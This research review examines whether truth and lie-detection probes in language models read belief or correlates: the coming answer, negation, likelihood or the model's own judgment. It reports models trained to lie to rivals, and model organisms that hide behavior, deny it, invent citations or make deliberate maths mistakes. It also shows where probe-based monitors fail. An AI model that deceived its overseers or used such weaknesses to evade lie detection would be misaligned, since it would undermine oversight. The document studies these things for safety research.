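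Failed training runs produced the constant answers. The original rewards were +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model that always lies earns (−1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25 points per trial, while one that lies only to rivals earns 1.25. Three of the four model families never learned to lie only to rivals under the original training setup. Qwen learned to do so after Jayabahu changed the rewards so that constant lying no longer earned points on average.

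How often a model lies doesn't by itself predict a reversed probe. In a version without letter codes, an instructed Mistral model lied on every rival trial, yet its ally-fitted probe scored 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it didn't reliably distinguish between allies and rivals. Among the recorded models that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, every ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or less at the last layer.

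Jayabahu also followed three Llama training runs from start to finish. In all three, the ally-fitted probe kept a perfect AUROC on rival trials until the model was lying to rivals more than 90% of the time. Its AUROC then collapsed as the lying rate rose slightly further. A developer who checked the probe halfway through training, when the model already lied on half of the rival trials, would have found nothing wrong with it.

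### Why the two studies reached different results

Most of the difference comes from which layer each study probed. Jayabahu's main results are for the last layer, where the network has nearly finished preparing its output, while Mallen and colleagues report results for a layer chosen to be as early as possible. In one run on a 42-layer Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe was intact through the first 16 layers, but its score fell from 0.354 at layer 26 to 0.008 at layer 27. In every model with reversed probes that Jayabahu plotted layer by layer, an ally-fitted probe at some earlier layer scored 1.000 on rival trials. Both studies therefore find that probes tend to track the truth in middle layers and the output in later ones. Both also find that the truth is still present in the last layer, because a probe trained on untruthful contexts with correct labels recovers it there.

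The tasks also differ in how the false answer relates to the truth. To lie to a rival in the game, a model has to find the bit and reverse it. Bob's answer follows from a different rule, and the model can produce it without knowing the correct answer. A probe that follows the output must therefore score close to 0 in the game. In the quirky models, such a probe makes some of Bob's errors but agrees with Alice on the other questions, so it can score above 0.5. Averaging over many models and kinds of question also hides any individual probes that track Bob's answers instead of the truth.

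On this evidence, monitors should probably read middle layers. But the layer rule might not have fixed Jayabahu's probes, and Jayabahu didn't keep the ally-trial AUROCs needed to apply it. For a bit that the prompt states outright, the rule might pick a very early layer that contains only a copy of the prompt. Reading a middle layer also protects against only one correlate, the coming answer. That layer may still represent a simulated person's view as strongly as the model's own.

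### Two probes that pass the same test

Researchers often fit a new probe to each model or prompt they want to compare. To check whether this is safe, Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals, from a mild hint to an order to lie without exception, while keeping the model's weights fixed. Probes fitted separately to the ally data for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on the rival data, which would suggest that some wordings made the model reverse its representation of the truth. Jayabahu then fitted one probe on a reference wording and used it unchanged on the other 14. Its AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

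The strictest wording produced the largest gap. The new probe and the unchanged one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986. Both probes used the same activations, so the difference must come from the probes themselves. This is the study's clearest example of training data that is consistent with two opposite interpretations, and testing on more ally trials would not have distinguished the two probes.

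A new probe sometimes does better than an unchanged one. Jayabahu applied a probe fitted on both allies and rivals in the ordinary game to a version in which the model has to work out the bit. For the Gemma model trained by reinforcement learning, the old probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a new probe fitted on the harder version reached 1.000. A low score may come from the fitting if the probe is new, or from a change in the activations if it is old.

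### A bit the model has to work out

Jayabahu used the harder version to test whether the probes fitted on both kinds of trial were only reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In this version, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The bit is then 0. Other prompts swap the queues or use "more than".

The rule changes so that a linear probe can't do the comparison itself. Let *s* be +1 if P is longer and −1 if Q is, and let *r* be +1 if the rule is "more than" and −1 if it is "fewer than". The bit is 1 when *s* and *r* are equal. A linear score *as* + *br* + *c* must be positive in both of those cases:

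$$a + b + c > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad -a - b + c > 0$$

Adding these gives *c* > 0. In the other two cases the score must be negative, and adding those conditions gives *c* < 0, a contradiction. So a linear probe can read the bit only if the network has combined the two facts. The same argument applies to the original game, where the true bit depends in the same way on the prescribed answer and on whether the speaker is an ally. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial can't have achieved its perfect score from those two features alone.

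In an instructed Gemma model, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, other probes could already read without error which queue was longer and which rule applied. The bit the first probe reads appears late, which is good evidence that the model does not simply copy it. A probe fitted on two phrasings of the comparison also worked on two new ones, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

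Jayabahu also deliberately aliased a training set by using only the "more than" rule, so that the bit always matched which queue was longer. A probe fitted on this data had an AUROC of exactly 0 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule was reversed, so the failure can occur with a correlate unrelated to lying.

The main result didn't fully carry over to the harder game. The AUROCs of probes fitted on ally trials fell below chance in late layers, to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen, but not close to 0. These models lied on only 55% and 64% of rival trials and sometimes gave allies the wrong bit. Three attempts to teach models the harder game by reinforcement learning failed. The near-zero AUROCs therefore come only from versions of one game in which the prompt states the bit and the model answers with a single token. In longer deceptive answers, the truth and the expected answer may differ in more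 than one way, and a probe could track a mixture of the two.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Jayabahu used steering to test whether the model relies on the state that the probe reads. Steering means adding a probe's direction to the activations and checking whether the answers change. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, adding the direction of the probe fitted on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added values were larger than typical activations.

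The instructed Gemma model was easier to influence. On rival trials where the bit was 1, steering at layer 32 with that same kind of direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while the ally-fitted direction moved it between 16% and 93%. The ally-fitted direction was the worse truth probe but had more control over the answer, as one would expect if it read something close to the answer the model was about to give. The two directions are different, not one direction with its sign reversed. They almost coincide in early layers but are more than 50 degrees apart in the last layers.

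The steering doesn't show that either direction is a belief. It pushed every trial the same way, so it may only have made the model favor one bit. On rival trials where the bit was 0, only the strongest negative push along the ally-fitted direction made any answers truthful. The small effects also don't show that the model ignores the bit. When Jayabahu removed the direction from the activations, new probes still recovered the bit perfectly, so the model could have kept using it.

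### "Told to deceive" as a stand-in for "lied"

As von Klinski and colleagues point out, the training labels of several lie detectors match the instruction to be honest or deceptive. Jayabahu works out how often such an instruction label agrees with a label for whether the model actually lied. Suppose half the trials have each instruction, and consider only trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. Let *d*_h be the share of lies under the honest instruction and *d*_d the share under the deceptive one. Under the honest instruction, the labels agree when the model tells the truth, and under the deceptive one they agree when it lies, so the rate of agreement is

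$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

A Llama model that lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive gives an agreement rate of 0.785. A fully obedient Gemma model gives a rate of 1, so the labels are again perfectly aliased. The more obedient the model, the less the probe's training data can show what the probe detects. It takes 500 trials at a rate of 0.95, and 2,500 at 0.99, to expect 25 on which the labels differ, and no number of trials is enough at a rate of 1.

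Some researchers also write the model's replies for it, as in two studies Jayabahu cites, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and by Natarajan and colleagues. Natarajan and colleagues put the same factual sentence after both instructions, so the training data contain no difference in truth for the probe to learn. In Jayabahu's own version, every inserted reply avoided stating the bit, so none was a lie. Probes still told the two instructions apart with an AUROC of at least 0.989, which fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 when the test used new games and new wordings. A high score on such data therefore shows only that the probe can detect the instruction.

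Jayabahu then tested instruction-trained probes on the model's own answers to rivals, using only trials with a deceptive instruction. A probe that detected lying should have given higher scores when the model obeyed and lied than when it refused to lie. Jayabahu trained each probe on four of the five wordings of the instruction and tested it on the remaining one. Only two wordings produced enough lies and enough refusals to lie for the test. The last-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the second probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

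Instruction-trained probes can be useful, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for them in strategic deception scenarios. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a related conflict between truth and instructions in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. They told the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person" and labelled true statements as lies because they broke the role. A probe that followed objective truth would have scored near 0, and one that followed the expected answer would have scored near 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, so they followed neither consistently.

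Those probes also scored about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so it had learned to reverse its ranking of true and false statements when the prompt asked for dishonesty. Such a probe might help detect dishonesty, but it isn't a truth probe in the sense that Jayabahu's second probe was meant to be. As in the secret-bit game, the direction that worked most widely had little effect on behavior. Steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along subject-specific directions increased that preference.

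### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

Even when a model isn't trying to deceive anyone, its own view can differ from the true answer because it is mistaken. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models with up to 14 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and to name the actors who played certain film roles. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model had answered a question both correctly and incorrectly, Lu took one answer of each kind and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu analysed only the pairs where, for each answer, the model gave at least 70% of the probability to either "yes" or "no".

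Cases where the model rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one show whether a probe tracks correctness or the model's own judgment. A probe for correctness should rank the rejected correct answers higher, and a probe for the model's judgment should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu read the activations at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it. Lu then built a probe by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, without using the model's judgments.

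For each model, Lu fitted this probe on mathematics and tested it on films, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for this order. Differences in the answers' likelihood or length don't seem to explain the pattern, because related probes still followed the model's judgment after Lu adjusted for both.

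This failure is more stubborn than Jayabahu's because correctness and the model's judgment weren't perfectly aliased in the training data. Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of its correct mathematics answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so correctness and judgment disagreed on 41% of the training examples. In the linear example, a probe built from averages would give the judgment signal only 0.18 times its usual weight. The judgment signal would have to be more than twice as strong as the correctness signal for the probe to track judgment instead, unless the correctness signal failed to carry over from one subject to the other.

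Lu's next experiment at least partly supports the second explanation. Lu constructed a direction for each property while balancing the other. For the correctness direction, this meant that the correct and incorrect answers each included, in effect, as many endorsed answers as rejected ones. Across subjects, the judgment direction ranked the conflicting cases as intended in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all eight, from 0.167 to 0.441. Even within a subject, it beat chance only for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, with 0.693. Lu found the same pattern on two standard tests of general knowledge and common misconceptions.

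A probe that follows a model's judgment, even when that judgment is wrong, could count as a success for someone who wants to know what the model believes. When a model endorses a wrong answer, it may have no other state that contains the right one, so the probe may be correctly detecting a mistaken belief. The labels recorded the truth, much as in the example of the uncle, but the probe ended up closer to the model's view, which would make it a poor tool for checking facts.

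However, a model might say "yes" to Lu's question without believing the answer, because the answer sounds fluent or familiar or because the model tends to stand by whatever it has just said. Lu notes that the measure can't distinguish commitment to an answer from a check of its correctness. Lu didn't intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the models use this state for anything beyond answering the question. Lu also selected cases strictly, keeping only 362 of 1,584 eligible mathematics questions for OLMo-3-7B, so the results can't show how often a correctness probe would be wrong in ordinary use.

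## Wording, plausibility and type of task

A state that correlates with belief can represent a property of the text, such as whether two names in a sentence usually go together, rather than someone's opinion or the answer a model is about to give. Early evidence came from inserting the word "not" into sentences.

### The first negation tests

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained nonlinear probes (small neural networks) on about 6,000 labelled statements covering six subjects, from animals to inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. The good results suggested that the probes had found a general representation of truth.

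Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30b, a Meta model with 60 layers, and added a dataset about capital cities. They then negated statements from two subjects, for example changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of the probes' accuracy across three late layers.

| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
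| Scientific facts | plain, other subjects | 0.81–0.83 |
| Negated facts | plain, other subjects | 0.37–0.41 |
| Negated facts | plain, all subjects, plus negated statements about companies | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | plain, other subjects | 0.72–0.77 |
| Negated companies | plain, other subjects | 0.43–0.56 |
| Negated companies | plain, all subjects, plus negated facts | 0.57–0.63 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about 50% right. A probe that ignored "not" would have got only about 18% of the negated facts right. The probes' accuracy fell between these two figures, so "not" affected their output, but not in the way it affects a statement's truth. Adding negated statements about another subject to the training set helped only a little, even though the set then included the plain version of every test statement.

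Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that matches truth only on plain statements. The results on scientific facts support this because they are clearly below 0.5. The results on companies are closer to chance, so they show only that the probes failed to transfer.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested CCS, which needs no labels, using each statement and its negation as a contrast pair. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score because the researchers can choose whether a high output means true or false. The probe had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, its average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each group was true.

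They had tried to prevent this by subtracting each group's average activation and dividing by the group's spread. After that step, a linear probe must give the two groups the same average score before it converts scores to probabilities. But the probes in these results had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use other differences between the groups. At one of the earlier layers tested, the probe had a low loss and 50% accuracy without clearly separating plain from negated statements, so it had found another feature. Neither feature matched truth even on the training data, so this failure is different from learning a correlate of truth. Checking the probe against a few labels would have exposed the problem.

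### Why clear labels leave correlates in place

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the problem to a known failure in image recognition. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a classifier may learn to recognize the ground instead of the animal, and will then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

The remedy is to add photographs of cows on sand, which anyone can label. The equivalent for a truth probe is to add true statements without the property that usually accompanies truth. Whether researchers can label such statements depends on the property. The first column of this table gives five of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples.

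| What a probe might track | A statement that would separate it from truth | Can researchers label the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| True and contains no negation | "Paris is not in Australia" | yes |
| True and written in the style of Wikipedia | a true claim in slang | yes |
| True and commonly believed | a truth that most people get wrong | yes, if experts agree on it |
| True and easily verified online | a truth that is hard to look up | only with evidence from elsewhere |
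| Accepted by the scientific community | a truth that scientists have not accepted | no |

Researchers leave out debatable statements, such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices", because they can't label them with confidence. The statements that remain are clear because people agree about them and can check them. Selecting for clarity therefore produces a dataset in which the true statements are also the ones that most people believe and can easily verify.

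Even careful selection leaves some doubtful items. Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts included the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. Like the labelling errors discussed earlier, a mistaken label of this kind favors a probe that tracks common belief.

### Two directions behind the negation failure

Negation is the easiest correlate in the table to study, and researchers now understand it fairly well. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximate the activations for a statement as

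$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here *μ* is the average activation for the topic and sentence type, *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t_G* always points from false to true, while *t_P* does so for plain statements but points from true to false for negated ones.

| Statement | *τ* (truth) | *p* (polarity) | *τp* |
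|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |

In the last column, *τp* is +1 whenever Paris and the named country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not". The second direction may therefore represent only whether the two names match. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) had already suggested such a feature and called it "close association", as between Beijing and China.

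*τ* and *τp* are always equal on plain statements, so this is another case of perfect aliasing. The two-direction model from earlier also applies, with *τ* as the belief and *τp* as the correlated state. If the two directions are perpendicular, with strengths α and β, a probe trained on plain statements works on negated ones when α > β and gives reversed answers when α < β.

Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions in Llama 3 8B from plain and negated statements on all topics but one, then tested them on the remaining topic. The general direction classified both kinds of statement well. The second direction was accurate on plain statements but had near-zero accuracy on negated ones. This is much stronger evidence of a correlated state than Levinstein and Herrmann's figures, because Bürger and colleagues identified the state, and its correlation with truth reversed almost completely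 where they predicted.

They then built a lie detector based on the general direction. On new topics it was about 94% accurate, no better than logistic regression trained on the same mix of plain and negated statements. CCS reached 82% with the same kind of contrast pair that Levinstein and Herrmann had used, so using negations as pairs does not always lead to results as poor as theirs.

The new detector correctly classified about 95% of 104 clearly true or false replies in role-played conversations, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In one of these conversations, an estate agent needs to sell a house with hidden termites. Neither method did very well on statements joined by "and" or "or", with average accuracies of 75% and 70%.

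Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activations and fitted new probes to what remained. A new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a direction learned from plain and negated statements about cities did not transfer to other topics. They infer that the model has features that correlate with truth only within a single topic. Balancing the training set across topics reduces the influence of these features, but researchers can do this only for topics they have thought to include.

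### How the result depends on layer and model

The relative strength of the two directions varies by layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the second direction explained about 38% and the general truth direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more.

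If we treat these shares as β² and α², the two-direction model predicts a score of (0.10 − 0.38)/0.48, or about −0.58, for a true negated statement at layer 7. It predicts 0 at layer 12 and a positive score in later layers. This matches the results from Poulis and colleagues' probes, which ranked negated statements in reverse at layers 4 to 10 but correctly in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. The direction that separated true from false plain statements about cities and the direction that did so for negated ones were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned.

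Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-direction picture as a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how it represents truth. They also say that early probes mainly capture polarity. That can't be quite right, because every plain statement has the same polarity, so polarity alone can't separate the true ones from the false ones. A "close association" between the early probes and polarity fits the data better.

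Larger models seem to have less trouble with negation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
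| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann attributed to the probes came from the model. They think a weak model represents truth differently in plain and negated statements, so no probe trained only on plain statements could transfer to negated ones. Linear and nonlinear probes performed about equally well in the stronger models, which gives this view some support.

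However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so "transferred" can mean only slightly better than chance. They also used one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so a later layer might have done better. The explanation also doesn't remove the problem for users of probes. If a model represents association more strongly than truth, a probe trained on plain statements will follow association, whether we blame the model or the probe.

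Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. This shows that the probes did not create the pattern themselves, but a probe that tracked association would pass the same check.

### Truth and likelihood

A model trained to predict text must track which words are likely to come next, and likely statements are often true. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to each statement.

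| Statements | Correlation between truth and likelihood |
|---|---|
| "The city of … is in …" | 0.85 |
| "The Spanish word … means …" | 0.95 |
| "The city of … is not in …" | −0.63 |
| "The Spanish word … does not mean …" | −0.89 |

The sign changes because "not" only partly affects the model's prediction of the next word. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. Many other countries would make it true, but each is less likely.

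A probe trained on plain statements could fail on negated ones because it tracks likelihood or because it tracks close association. These two properties nearly coincide in both kinds of statement, so the probe's reversed scores on negated statements show that it tracks some correlate of truth, but not which one.

To test likelihood separately, Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of 10,000 pieces of non-factual text. Each ended with either the word or word fragment that a LLaMA model ranked most likely or the one it ranked hundredth. A probe trained to tell these endings apart was accurate on the plain Spanish statements but did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood are negatively correlated. In the larger models, probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities generally transferred well to the other datasets, so they must use something other than likelihood.

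The plain Spanish statements are a weak test for the same reason. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and similar statements with "smaller", classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Likelihood predicts truth so well on those statements that this result does not by itself rule out that the probes track likelihood.

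Marks and Tegmark also steered the models along each probe's direction and measured how far the output moved from "false" towards "true". A score of 1 means that the steered model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction built from averages of plain and negated statements about cities scored 0.85. A direction built the same way from the likelihood data scored 0.70, despite being a poor truth probe. They suggest that this may be because the test used plain Spanish statements, where likelihood and truth agree. A direction can therefore change whether a model labels a statement true without representing truth.

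Probes on newer models can still track likelihood instead of truth. When von Klinski and colleagues made the false answer the more likely one, some lie-detection probes failed and others scored perfectly, so which of the two a probe tracks depends heavily on its training data.

Probes trained on data that separates truth from likelihood can still track other correlates of truth. Marks and Tegmark say that, because they used simple, uncontroversial statements, they can't distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Bao and colleagues likewise expect their probes to capture the overlap between accepted beliefs and facts.

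### Probes trained on one type of task

Negation and likelihood are unusual cases because researchers can identify the correlate and build examples in which the correlation reverses. When a probe fails on a different type of task, the cause is usually much less clear.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly, rather than whether a given statement is true. They used seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and report their main results for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred between similar sets of trivia questions but did badly on most other combinations of training and test data. Training on six datasets did not solve the problem for the seventh, and neither did using a nonlinear probe.

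They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of these probes had less than 15% of their activations in common, and Azizian and colleagues conclude that each task has its own representation of truth. The low overlap doesn't establish this, because, as noted earlier, the features that keep nonzero weights under this kind of penalty are chosen arbitrarily from among correlated ones. Two sparse probes could read the same signal and have no activations in common.

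They also found that most of their ordinary probes pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It can mislead too, because it counts parts of the activations that hardly vary and so hardly affect the scores. Ying and colleagues propose weighting it by the covariance *Σ* of the test activations:

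$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated. Probe A has weights of 1 and 5, and probe B has weights of 1 and −5. Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 25)/26, or −0.92, which makes them look almost opposite. Weighting each term by the activation's variance gives (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25), or about 0.995. The two probes give almost the same scores because the second activation barely changes.

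In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The high figure is partly expected, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. Researchers can use it to detect that two probes disagree, but not to identify what either probe tracks.

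Azizian and colleagues' low transfer scores don't depend on either measure of similarity, so the failure to transfer is real. But the experiments don't identify the states that the probes read. A trivia probe might track how familiar a name is, and a mathematics probe might track the length of a calculation, but the experiments don't test such explanations.

More varied training data can help. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a probe for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Its accuracy was 82% on new questions from the same set but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether the answers were correct gave 63% in both cases. They then trained probes on more than 40 datasets, which raised accuracy to about 70% on types of task not in the training data. Variety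 mattered more than the number of examples, since an average of about ten per dataset was enough.

These results are more encouraging than those of Azizian and colleagues, perhaps because the training data covered many more tasks. But adding tasks does not rule out a correlate that all the datasets share. Liu and colleagues had GPT models write the false answers for some of their datasets, so a probe could partly be detecting how those answers were written.

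### Harder questions and different prompts

Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task while keeping the subject the same. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on plain statements about cities transferred to negations and to pairs of statements joined by "and". The probes did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

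Training on an easier counting task did not fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a new probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations held some information about the answer that the first probe missed. The model can compare two cities without counting, so the first probe may have learned to read the result of that comparison instead of a count. Its performance dropped as soon as the lists contained three cities.

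In other cases, a new probe does badly too. Correct and incorrect equations were much harder to separate in multi-step arithmetic than in single-step sums, possibly because the model has not computed the answer by the end of the equation. If so, it has no belief about the answer for a probe to misread.

Rephrasing the prompt can also make a probe fail, even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with prompts that put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, probes trained on the two kinds of prompt had almost perpendicular directions in many layers. Probes trained without the question also did much worse at some layers when the prompt included it.

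Part of the change came from the extra words, since putting the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright" before the statement also changed the direction, though less than a request to judge the statement did. The model probably represents the same judgment differently after the phrase, or the probe also picks up features of the prompt, because a nonsense phrase is unlikely to change what a model believes about Paris. We can't tell which from the drop in performance.

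Asking for a judgment in the prompt sometimes improved transfer. Probes trained on single-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts without this request and 1.0 with it. Probes trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without the request but reached 0.96 with it. So a failure to transfer between tasks under one prompt does not mean that the model has no common representation of truth.

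Haller and colleagues tested probes on altered versions of statements in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle* (October 2025), which Poulis and colleagues also cite. True and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the representations depend on superficial resemblance, but it would also happen if the model understood the altered statements less well. A test that distinguishes these explanations would need unfamiliar statements that the model demonstrably understands.

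### General and specific directions together

Some experiments suggest that a model has one general representation of truth, and others that it has many. Ying and colleagues argue that both can be right, because a model has some directions that track truth in many domains, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain may mix these directions. If it relies mostly on the domain-specific ones, it will fail in other domains even though a general direction exists.

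They tested this on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these types generally transferred well to the others. To find the specific directions, they trained a probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then did the same for groups of related datasets, and finally trained probes on single datasets using the information that was left.

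Those last probes were still accurate on their own type of statement but close to chance on the others, so the directions they use count as correlates here. Bürger and colleagues' leftover features for cities are similar. Neither experiment shows what these directions represent.

Further training of the model can also change how well a probe transfers. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements, then tested them on answers that a model had changed to agree with a user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. A probe trained on the combined data still did well in the chat model, so the information was still available, but the directions that worked for ordinary statements had become less useful for detecting this kind of false answer.

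The success of combined training is limited evidence for a general direction, because a probe can succeed by combining directions that are each specific to one subject. Suppose a model represents truth about cities along one direction and truth about arithmetic along another, perpendicular to the first. A probe that adds the two directions together will work on both subjects but fail on a third subject with its own direction. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that adding together the weights of probes trained separately on each task worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks.

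The way to tell these cases apart is to leave whole domains out of training. Liu and colleagues did this and reached about 70% accuracy, which suggests that some of the signal is shared, though many errors remain. Ying and colleagues recommend making the training data as varied as possible, but warn that a probe trained this way may still miss new kinds of deception.

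## Failures with other causes

Suppose a probe separates lies from honest answers with 95% accuracy in ordinary conversations, but only 60% in a model trained to keep a secret. The probe may have tracked a state correlated with belief, but four other causes would produce the same drop.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing belief | The model never held the belief that the labels assume | The model doesn't rely on the belief in other tasks where it matters |
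| Changed belief | The new context gave the model a different belief | The model reasons from the new belief and stands by it when challenged |
| Changed encoding | The model still holds the belief but represents it along another direction | The belief still guides behavior, and a new probe can read it along a different direction |
| Misplaced threshold | The scores still rank the cases correctly, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | AUROC stays high within the new context, and moving the cut-off restores accuracy |

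When a probe tracks a state correlated with belief, the model still holds the belief and uses it, but the probe's errors match some other property, such as the answer the model is about to give. A drop in accuracy alone does not show any of this, and a probe can fail for several reasons at once.

### The belief was never there

On a common definition, a model lies when it says something it believes is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, which the researchers' summary compares to a sneeze. In either case, the statement would be wrongly labeled as a lie, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it.

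Researchers often test lie detectors on model organisms trained to deceive. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models with openly available weights and found limited evidence that the models in most families held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The makers of three families had checked only that the deceptive behavior appeared. In another family, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data, but even it might have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

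Many of these organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The ordinary version has no secret, but its answers falsely reported hidden goals or similar behavior on 17% to 27% of the questions in three sets. Its statements about itself are therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

Labels can also be wrong when nobody has trained the model to deceive. One benchmark counts a model as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly under harmless wordings but wrongly under a harmful one. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the benchmark's answer key. Its answers differed from the key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest. Some of the supposed lies may have been reasonable answers to flawed questions.

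### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Of the seven kinds of organism, four had habits such as inventing citations about AI safety or dodging requests that could increase animal suffering. One kind believed that the user was female, another believed that the user was male, and the last deliberately made mistakes on mathematics questions in English. All the organisms denied the behavior when asked about it directly.

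The researchers wrote a system prompt describing each behavior and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. A second model made small corrections to these responses. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the corrected responses without the prompt, so that the behavior no longer depended on it.

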